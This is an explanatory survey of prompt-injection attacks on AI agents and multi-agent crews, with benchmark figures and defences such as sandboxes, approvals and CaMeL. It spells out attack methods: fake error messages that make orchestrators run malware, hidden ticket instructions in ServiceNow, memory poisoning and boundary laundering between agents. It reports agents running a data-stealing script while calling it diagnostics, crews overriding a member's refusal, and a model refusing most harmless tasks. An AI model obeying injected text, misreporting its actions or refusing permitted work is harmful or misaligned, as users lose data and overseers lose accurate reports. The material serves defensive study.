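Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw with 11 models in *ASEval*. They used AI models to write 742 harmless conversations, each with a folder of realistic files, and then altered these to create 1,512 tests. Each test targeted one harm, such as stealing data, deleting files or planting a false memory. Of the tests, 786 used standard injection techniques. The other 726 used techniques designed for agents, which spread a harmful task over several messages, hid it in a file or skill, or buried it in a reasonable request.

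The researchers ran each test three times in a temporary, isolated container. Claude Opus 4.5 then used the full record of the agent's actions to judge whether the harm had occurred, because an agent can give a harmless answer after it has already sent out data. The researchers labelled 200 of these records by hand and disagreed with Claude's judgement on only seven.

The table shows the share of tests in which the harm occurred, for four of the models and for all 11 on average.

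| Model running OpenClaw | Standard techniques, at least one of three runs | Agent-specific techniques, at least one of three runs | Agent-specific techniques, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.9% | 19.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.9% | 60.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.3% | 77.7% | 43.7% |
| Average of 11 models | 22.9% | 47.4% | 21.8% |

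The chance of harm in a single run works out to about 15% for the standard techniques and 34% for the agent-specific ones. Both are lower than the figures for harm in at least one of three runs.

Neither figure measures the risk from the supplier's document, because in nearly half of the tests the harmful content was in the user's own message. Some tests had no attacker at all, only a vague request to clean up a folder, which the agent could take too far. When a single injected instruction came from a file, web page or other tool result, harm occurred at least once in 13.6% of tests. The rate was 40.9% when the instruction was in one user message and 51.3% when the researchers spread it over several turns. They suggest that the rate was lower for tool results because models give them less weight than the user's words and because OpenClaw adds protective text to them.

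Ma and colleagues also rated the severity of each case. Agent-specific techniques caused harm more often than standard ones, but successful attacks of both kinds were about equally severe. With agent-specific techniques, the average rate was 52.7% for system administration and 38.2% for document review. The researchers attribute this difference to the greater number of powerful tools in administration.

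Memory and skills remained weak points even for good models. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rates, yet it still did the intended harm at least once in 33% of the agent-specific tests with malicious skills. In one memory test, the user asked the agent to save the conventions in a handbook supposedly written by a former administrator. The handbook recommended including complete configuration files in documentation, and all 11 models saved this recommendation. The next summary they wrote leaked nothing, but when the user later asked for a guide for a new colleague, every model put passwords and other secrets into it.

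The available defences helped little. Two ready-made screening models detected between 2.7% and 17.8% of the harmful runs, depending on the screening model, the agent's model and the type of attack. An April 2026 version of OpenClaw had tighter isolation and marked tool results as untrusted. In that version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate on the agent-specific tests fell from 60.5% to 56.5%, while Qwen3.5-35B's stayed at 77.7%.

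The study is limited to one platform, and it used Claude Opus 4.5 both to write the attacks and to judge the results, but its comparison between models is still informative. With the same harness and privileges, an agent running the weakest model was about five times as likely to do harm as one running the best. Even the best model failed often enough that the agent's owner would need other protection.

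### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides AI systems into five levels according to how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the second level the model chooses between paths, at the third it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which the paper argues should not be developed, the model writes and runs new code.

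The researchers examined how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that it can make a system more useful but also increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code can cause breaches the developers did not foresee. Because the researchers see many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit in full autonomy, they recommend semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

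Supporters of full autonomy hope it will lead to more general AI, which could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. A more immediate objection is that coding agents run code to find out whether their changes work, which makes "no clear benefit" hard to accept. Their analysis is also qualitative and doesn't estimate how much risk each level adds.

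Much of the disagreement depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their five-level scale omits the constraints and puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top. An agent that writes and runs code in a locked-down sandbox would therefore be fully autonomous on the scale but not by the definition. OpenClaw running with all its user's privileges is much closer to what they warn against.

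The makers of coding agents let their agents execute code but try to constrain it, mainly with sandboxes, narrow credentials and approvals. If these constraints hold when an agent is hijacked, they address much of the security concern about code execution while preserving most of its benefit.

### Sandboxes

Nobody can list every program an agent might run, and a sandbox is the most direct answer to this problem because it restricts any command. It also doesn't rely on a person to review commands carefully. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, an active sandbox in VS Code still restricts terminal commands when the user has turned off all approval prompts.

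A sandbox has no effect on tools that run outside it. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, and add-on tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Default settings can also leave gaps. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* notes that the Copilot sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default. A programmer who turned it on and changed nothing else would protect many files on the computer, but a hijacked agent could still send out any file it could read.

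The agent's work also has to leave the sandbox. Docker's *Workspace trust* explains that in its standard setup, changes to the project folder appear on the user's computer immediately. That folder can contain build files and scripts that other programs run automatically. A hijacked agent could write a harmful script inside the sandbox that the programmer's tools later run outside it.

### Narrow credentials

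Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do in systems beyond the computer it runs on. For instance, the agent that writes the import script could have a read-only key to one code repository. An attacker who stole the key could not use it to get into the company's other projects.

Narrow credentials only work if the agent cannot find broader ones. An agent with its user's full access to the disk may come across the programmer's own passwords, so it also needs a sandbox or a separate account. Narrow credentials also cannot prevent misuse of a permission that the task requires. An agent that publishes software must have the right to publish, so it can still become a confused deputy, tricked into using that right for an attacker.

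### Approvals

Approvals let a person stop an action before it happens, which matters because some actions are impossible to undo. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that stopping an agent does not reverse commands or network requests it has already completed. Claude Code can restore files it has edited, but not a database on another company's server.

Fatigue makes approvals less reliable. Someone who has confirmed 50 harmless commands may confirm the next one without reading it, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. GitHub calls approving every tool call "tedious", so VS Code runs some tools, such as those that read files, without approval.

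Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, the user's messages introduced parts of a data-stealing script one at a time, each presented as routine maintenance. Ten of the 11 models ran the finished script, and the agent reported only that it had submitted diagnostics. Someone who approved each step separately would have had little reason to worry until the last one. Mitchell and colleagues argue for human control by citing a false alarm from 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. A programmer often can't make such a comparison, having only the command and the agent's own explanation of it.

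Some companies now use a model to reduce the number of approval prompts. In recent versions of Claude Code, a classifier reviews most actions by default and blocks the risky ones. Microsoft offers a similar option and warns that its assessments can be mistaken. The screening models did poorly in the OpenClaw tests, which is a reason for caution, although those were general-purpose products and a reviewer built for commands may do better. The Stack quotes the GitHub researcher, Michael Stepankin, as saying that better models may eventually need fewer confirmations, but that for now people have to monitor them carefully.

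The measures work best together. Suppose the agent that reads the supplier's document runs in a sandbox with a copy of the project, a read-only key and no connection to unknown addresses. If the agent follows the hidden instruction, it cannot email the company's files or publish anything, but it can still add a harmful line to the import script. Docker advises users to review files from a sandbox as they would a contribution from someone they don't trust. In this case, the programmer would have to find the harmful line before running the script.

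## How often the same model is hijacked in chat, coding, browsing and desktop work

A harmful line can end up in the import script only if the agent follows the supplier's hidden instruction, and how often a model does this depends on the kind of work. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, all 200 attempts to hijack the model in a constrained coding environment failed, according to the technology site VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% when the attacker had up to 200 attempts, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

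Developers publish such results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. VentureBeat compared the documents available by spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had reported results for tool use, coding, browsing and computer use (desktop work through the graphical interface). OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. Most of the figures below are therefore about Claude.

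None of the four settings is plain chat. The closest is tool use, where the model calls ready-made tools, much like an assistant with email access. A chatbot that can only reply would be hard to include because the tests mostly count harmful actions, which it can't take.

### What the percentages measure

Testers build scenarios, each with a task for the agent and a harmful goal for the attacker. They can then measure the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In the coding test in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of all attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The second measure matters more if an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

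How often a model is hijacked also depends on the kind of attacker. Some tests use a fixed set of injections, which makes it easy to compare models, but a model may do well only because it has learned to resist those injections. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the model responds. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers to break defences whose reported failure rates were near zero, and Anthropic cites their work as a reason not to rely on fixed sets.

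Anthropic's own tests are only partly adaptive. For coding, it used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the latest ones. The browser attacks came from tests of an older model, Opus 4.7. An attacker who could adapt to the newest model would probably succeed more often in both settings.

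### Results for four Claude models

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in the July tests, first without added safeguards and then with them. All four models used extended thinking, which means they wrote out their reasoning before acting.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
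| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |

Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 66 times as often in browsing as in coding. Sonnet 5 did worst in computer use, so the most vulnerable setting varied by model.

Part of the difference between columns comes from the tests themselves. The scenarios were different, and the attacker had 200 attempts at each one in coding and computer use but only 10 in browsing. The safeguards Anthropic added also differed. Coding and computer use had only probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, while browsing had auto mode, which also has a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Comparisons between models in the same column are more reliable.

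The zeros for browsing are impressive, especially as safeguards used to help much less. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. But The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is too strong. Auto mode stopped the attacks on Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, and the attackers had practised on an older model. Schneier (2026) concludes more modestly in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

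A safeguard against misuse by users may have made some injections more likely to work. In the September coding test, Opus 5's hijack rate without probes was 2.68%, up from 0.56%, and the attacker succeeded in 27 scenarios, up from 13. This time Anthropic included cases in which a classifier for dangerous cyber or biology content handed the request to the older Opus 4.8. That handover probably explains much of the increase, because the attacker had trained on older models. The newer Fable 5.1, which has the same arrangement, had a rate of 9.26% without probes and 2.05% with them.

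Anthropic has released several models since. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, in every injection test. Fable 5.2 followed in November.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

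1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, the 63% mentioned earlier. Real results can be far from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

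The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the July computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, which is about 15 successes. All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. If the successes had been spread evenly and independently, about nine scenarios would be expected to have at least one.

When an attack's chance of success varies between scenarios but stays constant within each one, the formula always overestimates the average chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than constant odds would predict, but Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

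Attempts on different victims aren't independent either. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the attack has a 0.5% chance of working and the outcomes are independent, it would compromise about five inboxes. But if all the victims use the same model with the same settings, the email might work on nearly all of them or on none. In the extreme case, there is a 0.5% chance that all thousand inboxes are compromised, and otherwise none are. The average is still five, but a company that could cope with five compromised inboxes may not survive a thousand.

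### Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan built an outside test with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. It collected injections against leading models through public competitions, then removed duplicates and kept the attacks that worked well across models. The version in the September card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. Each attack tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money.

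A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 1.0%. The 15-attempt rate differed by setting:

- 0.0% in tool use
- 0.3% in coding
- 4.1% in computer use

Gray Swan ran this test without Anthropic's injection probes. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 was also weakest in computer use. This is better evidence of a difference between settings than Anthropic's table because each setting had the same number of attempts, although the scenarios still differed.

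Models from other developers did worse in that version. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 15-attempt rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes a newer Gray Swan tracker in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks. Claude models were close behind, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance. The choice of model can therefore matter even more than the setting.

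These rates depend on the test as well as the model. Opus 5's 15-attempt rate was 2.0% in the July version of the benchmark and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks and began including handovers to the older model. The September card also leaves out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model usually work better against it.

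Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. But Anthropic uses its attack tool, and Gray Swan developed some other safety tests with Nvidia, so it isn't a complete outsider.

### Success rates and expected harm

A low success rate does not make an agent a small risk. For a given number of attacks, the expected harm is

expected harm = attacks × success rate × average harm per success

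Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of attacks on a chatbot succeed and each success costs $100 because the attacker gets one private conversation. A hundred attacks would then cost $3,000 on average. If only 0.5% of attacks on a coding agent succeed, but each success costs $100,000 because the attacker gets access to a company's code, a hundred attacks would cost $50,000 on average. Attacks on the coding agent succeed one-sixtieth as often, but their expected cost is nearly 17 times as high.

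The same reasoning applies to Fable 5.1, whose 15-attempt attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was about 14 times as high in computer use as in coding. Coding would still be the riskier use if a successful attack on a coding agent did more than 14 times as much damage. That depends on each agent's blast radius. A hijacked desktop agent logged in to a company's bank account could easily do more damage than a hijacked coding agent in a sandbox.

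A buyer who compares products by attack success rate alone may therefore put the strongest model into the job with the greatest privileges and assume it is safe. The rates are more useful for choosing between models for the same job, where the possible harm is similar.

### What the tests leave out

Anthropic says it deliberately made its coding and computer-use tests easier for attackers than real conditions, where an attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and can't practise on it. Attacks by outsiders on the finished product would be a useful check. For earlier models, Anthropic reported results from a live bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

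Developers also have an interest in good results, and they choose the scenarios, the number of attempts and which safeguards to switch on. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the unflattering coding figures for Fable 5.1. It also disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier results. A change in default settings had left thinking switched on in tests meant to run without it. Rivals that publish a single score, or none, are harder to check. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems still have no standard benchmark.

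The largest omission is groups of agents. The tests above all measure whether a single agent follows an instruction hidden in material it reads, but not whether it would follow the same instruction in a report from another agent that had already been hijacked. A model might well be more likely to follow an instruction from another agent than one from a web page.

The Opus 5 card contains a hint of this problem. Anthropic had another model, Mythos 5, review the card's draft alignment section, which assesses whether the model behaves as intended. The review criticised the draft for not discussing how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. It also mentioned preliminary internal measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can relay other agents' claims to the user without verifying them. Anthropic broadly accepted the review and plans to include multi-agent settings in future assessments.

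## Crews: when one agent passes a harmful request to a stronger one

An orchestrator that relays other agents' claims without verifying them can give the user a wrong answer. It also decides which agent acts next, so if it acts on a false report from one crew member, it may give another a task that the user never wanted.

### How a crew hands over work

A crew usually works in rounds. The orchestrator sends a member an instruction in ordinary language, the member does the work and reports back, and the orchestrator uses the report to choose the next agent. If a member reports that a file would not open, the orchestrator may try a different agent or method. This flexibility is one of the main reasons for building a crew.

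*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data in these reports, such as the text of a web page, from metadata about the work, such as error messages and progress notes. The orchestrator relies on the metadata to decide what to do next. Data and metadata both arrive as text, so an attacker can write a web page that looks like an error message. Once the web-reading agent has copied the page into a report, the text looks to the orchestrator like another agent's account of a technical problem.

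*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which one agent calls another like a tool, and the second agent treats the first as its user. An instruction from a stranger's web page then reaches the second agent where a person's request would normally be. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that members of such a crew carry out the orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them. In the OpenClaw tests, harmful content succeeded about three times as often in a single user message as in a tool result, so passing on a tool result as a user's request helps the attacker.

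Frameworks for building crews differ in how much they pass from one agent to the next. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) compares Microsoft's AutoGen, which gives the next agent the complete conversation, with CrewAI, whose orchestrator often summarises or rewords the request. An agent with the full history is more likely to notice an attack that a summary would hide, but it also reads the attacker's own words.

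### Requests from other agents

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models available in July 2025 would install malware on a test computer. The number that did so at least once depended on where the request came from:

- 17 models when it came from the user
- 15 when it was in a document that the agent retrieved
- 18 when it came from another agent

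Llama 4 resisted both the user and the document but ran the malware for another agent.

Each model had up to 18 runs and counted as vulnerable if one attack succeeded, so the result for other agents doesn't mean that every such request worked. The user's message and the document also contained sentences meant to fool the model, while the second agent in the crew received only the command, so a model trained to notice manipulation had less to notice. The experiment shows that a handover can remove warning signs, but it is weaker evidence that models trust other agents simply because they are agents.

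Whether a model ran the malware for another agent also depended on its tools. When the researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections, none ran the malware at another agent's request, although a user or a document could still mislead all three. With a file-search tool that could also start other programs, all three ran it for another agent too.

### How a web page made crews run malicious code

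Triedman and colleagues attacked crews built with AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks, and changed the default settings as little as possible. A file or web page showed a false error message saying that the crew had to run a file to read it. The reading agent reported the supposed error, and the orchestrator told a code-running agent to run the file. The file contained a program that would have given the attacker remote control of the computer, but the researchers had altered the code-running agent to record the attempt instead of running the file.

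In the main test, the user asked the crew to open a web page that led it to download a malicious file. The table shows how often the attack worked with each orchestrator and model. The last column shows how often the crew ran malicious code when the user openly asked for it, averaged over the models.

| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
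| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 6% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 50% |

The paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five orchestrators, but these don't match the table. The fixed-order crew's average of 58% is below the table's lowest figure for any single model, so either the average or the table must be wrong, or they cover different runs. Either way, the attack often worked, and sharing the full conversation did not make AutoGen's crews clearly safer than CrewAI's.

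GPT-4o gives the clearest evidence that the crew itself made a difference. When users openly asked for malicious code, crews running on GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran the code. When the request came through the web page, they ran the code in 58% to 90% of tests. The two Gemini models never refused an open request and ran the code about 40% of the time, so the crew made less difference for them.

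Three older kinds of injected instruction succeeded 0% or 1% of the time. Triedman and colleagues conclude that their attack is distinct from indirect prompt injection. It still fits the usual definition, but its target is new. The attacker gives the orchestrator false information about the state of the work, and the orchestrator then finds an agent that can "fix" the problem.

Attacks also worked through other kinds of content. With a malicious file already on the computer, the average success rate was 67% to 77% in AutoGen and 58% in CrewAI, but only 3% in MetaGPT. In AutoGen, a screenshot of the malicious page worked 27% to 36% of the time, even though it contained no text that a program could copy directly. Crews occasionally followed an attack that the researchers read aloud in a video.

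Stealing data was harder than taking control of the computer, probably because it took more steps. In a CrewAI crew with GPT-4o in every role, attacks through a web page stole data 27% of the time and gained remote control 62% of the time.

#### When a member refuses

In several runs, a crew did harm even though one of its agents had recognised the danger. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning people not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In some CrewAI runs, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead.

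A refusal protects a crew only if the orchestrator stops in response. An orchestrator designed to work around obstacles can treat the refusal as one more failed step. The researchers describe these runs as individual examples and give no rate, so the runs show that a crew can override a member's refusal but not how often this happens.

### Newer tests

Those experiments used models from 2024. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 in a crew with an orchestrator, a database agent and an email agent. The database agent could open a private table only if the user had permission to see it. The attacker lacked that permission, so the researchers placed the injection in a public table and waited for a privileged employee to ask an ordinary question. If the attack worked, the database agent fetched the staff's social security numbers and told the orchestrator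 to have them emailed to the attacker.

Four of the five models leaked the numbers at least once. GPT-4.1-mini did so about once every four to nine questions, depending on the database and how much the attacker knew about it. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all 3,000 attempts.

However, a mixed crew with Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles still leaked the numbers about once every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had reworded the injection so that the orchestrator could no longer recognise it as an attack. When the models swapped roles, leaks were rare, and four of the six tests had none. A company that combines a cheap model with a strong one is therefore safer using the strong one to read outside material than to direct the work.

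In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on AgentDojo, an established injection benchmark, with its tools divided among specialist agents under an orchestrator. Without special protection, 36.1% of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

This is a large improvement, though its size is uncertain because the attacks differed from those of 2025. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it detected features of a security test, and these refusals may have lowered its attack rate. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result of zero does not mean it would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

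### ServiceNow's Now Assist

Many companies use ServiceNow's software to handle IT support tickets and other internal requests, and Now Assist adds AI agents to it. Aaron Costello, then head of security research for business software at the firm AppOmni, found that a harmless-looking agent could recruit a more powerful one. The Hacker News (2025) reported his findings in November.

Now Assist agents can work together even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. When one agent can't finish a task, an orchestrator searches the discoverable agents in the same team for one that can. By default, ServiceNow marks each published agent as discoverable and groups agents in the same chat channel into one team. The result works much like a crew, except that its membership may come from default settings rather than deliberate design.

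Costello set up two ready-made agents for an administrator. One sorted support tickets and only needed to read them, while the other could also create and change records. He then used an ordinary account that could create tickets but not read other people's, and hid an instruction in one of its tickets. The attack took four steps:

1. The administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket.
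2. The agent read the hidden instruction, which called for the contents of a confidential ticket.
3. The orchestrator found the second agent, which could both read that ticket and change records.
4. The second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it.

The attacker's account could not read the confidential ticket, but the administrator's could. By default, Now Assist agents act with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they are reading. The second agent therefore carried out the attacker's hidden instruction with the administrator's permissions, which made it a confused deputy. In other tests, Costello made an ordinary user an administrator and emailed the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all the tests.

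ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. He agrees that this "isn't a bug in the AI", but blames the default settings. ServiceNow has a point, because no agent exceeded its user's permissions. But the company chose defaults that let agents recruit one another, and Costello says many administrators don't know this happens. The updated documentation helps only customers who read it and then change their settings.

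Costello recommends requiring a person to approve every change to a record and every outgoing email. He also advises companies to put agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one job, so that a hijacked ticket reader could recruit only agents on its own team. Both measures are sensible, although approvals have the weaknesses already seen with coding agents. AppOmni also recommends monitoring, which it sells. In the same month, it announced a product for detecting such attacks on ServiceNow (AppOmni, 2025).

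### The supplier's document in a three-agent crew

Suppose the company replaces its single coding agent with a crew, in the hope of making the price-import script safer. A reader agent opens outside documents but can't run commands. A coder agent can run commands but never opens outside documents. An orchestrator passes work between them and has no other tools.

The supplier's document now contains a false note saying that the price list can be read only after running an attached program. The reader reports this as a technical problem, the orchestrator asks the coder to solve it, and the coder runs the program. The crew has added three things to the attack:

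- A new route to code execution: the reader can't run anything, but its report can cause another agent to do so.
- Borrowed authority: the coder uses the programmer's files and keys to carry out a request that came from the supplier's document.
- A blurred record of who asked: the coder received its task from the orchestrator, so its own log doesn't mention the document.

A single coding agent that read the document itself could do just as much harm, but splitting the work may have given the company a false sense of security. A reviewer who looked only at the reader's tools would call the reader harmless and might let it open documents from anyone. But its blast radius includes everything the orchestrator can get other agents to do.

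### Limiting roles and signing messages

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences in a six-agent crew that analysed financial documents. Without the defences, 31% of attacks passed between agents succeeded, and 28% of attacks that manipulated the orchestrator succeeded. These rates are pessimistic because the researchers tested three older models and reported the highest rate in each case.

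One defence restricted each agent to the tools its role required. In tests, this stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. It would not protect the price-import crew, because the coder's role includes running code.

Another defence attached a digital signature and a record of earlier contributors to every message. Paul and Nandy report that this cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent can still send a harmful message under its own name. The record of contributors could show that the message came from an outside document, but this helps only if the receiving agent or its software acts on it.

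Together, the four defences, which included message filters and a monitor for unusual communication, reduced the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. The test used only a fixed set of attacks.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions at all. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains how the parts work together:

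1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it, and it can block a tool call that breaks a rule.

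For the price list, the program might open the document, have the quarantined model extract the prices, and then write them to a table. The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't add a step that runs the attached program. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack.

#### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a crew can still be hijacked when every member uses CaMeL. They asked a crew running on GPT-5.2 to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, including the hidden instruction, and added a step that emailed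 the data to an outsider.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because text loses its untrusted label when it passes between agents. They also prove a result about any crew of at least two agents, arranged as a tree under one orchestrator, in which some tool returns untrusted text. If users can ask for any tool's result to go into a request to another agent, some request will let the untrusted text influence another agent's plan. Even an agent at the bottom of the tree is exposed, because the agent above it can call it a second time with a request based on its first answer. The proof does not show how common such requests are.

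The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each handover into two parts. The receiving agent's planning model receives only a trusted instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient". The content travels separately with its labels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

#### Its cost in completed tasks

On the AgentDojo-based benchmark, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent used the gap between agents.

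The researchers measured how the defenses affected task completion on 112 tasks from a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work. Using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The extra loss from multi-CaMeL was within the margin of error for every model, so most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself.

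Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can change its plan after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program. In some runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for other dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

Whether CaMeL is worth losing one task in seven depends on what a hijacked crew could do. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so on those tests the defence made it less useful without measurably improving security. For such a model, CaMeL would help only by stopping attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. That could justify the lost tasks in a crew that makes payments, but probably not in one that only drafts internal summaries.

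#### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than it protects the information those actions use. If the supplier's document contains a false bank account number, the quarantined model can extract it and the program can pay the wrong account without departing from its plan. Rules about data can block some of these payments, but a company has to write them, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without any. An attacker can also influence which of the planned paths the program takes. For example, if the plan is to pay urgent invoices immediately, an attacker can trigger immediate payment by marking an invoice as urgent.

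*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the design doesn't fit tasks in which the untrusted material itself sets out the steps. For example, an agent that installs the supplier's software by following the manual can't plan everything before it reads the manual.

Garby, Gordon and Sands, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), found that CaMeL's interpreter can also miss indirect influence. A value may keep its trusted label even though the program chose it because of something in an untrusted document. Multi-CaMeL has the same weakness because it extends the same interpreter. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing with a simpler language that is easier to check. CaMeLoT checks plans before they run, while CaMeL applies its rules at each tool call.

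Multi-CaMeL also assumes that each agent takes requests from only one other agent, except a single orchestrator at the top, which serves the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues have not extended their guarantee to agents that share notes or message one another freely. Such a group may have no single user whose request every plan can start from.

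## Instructions that copy themselves through swarms and meshes

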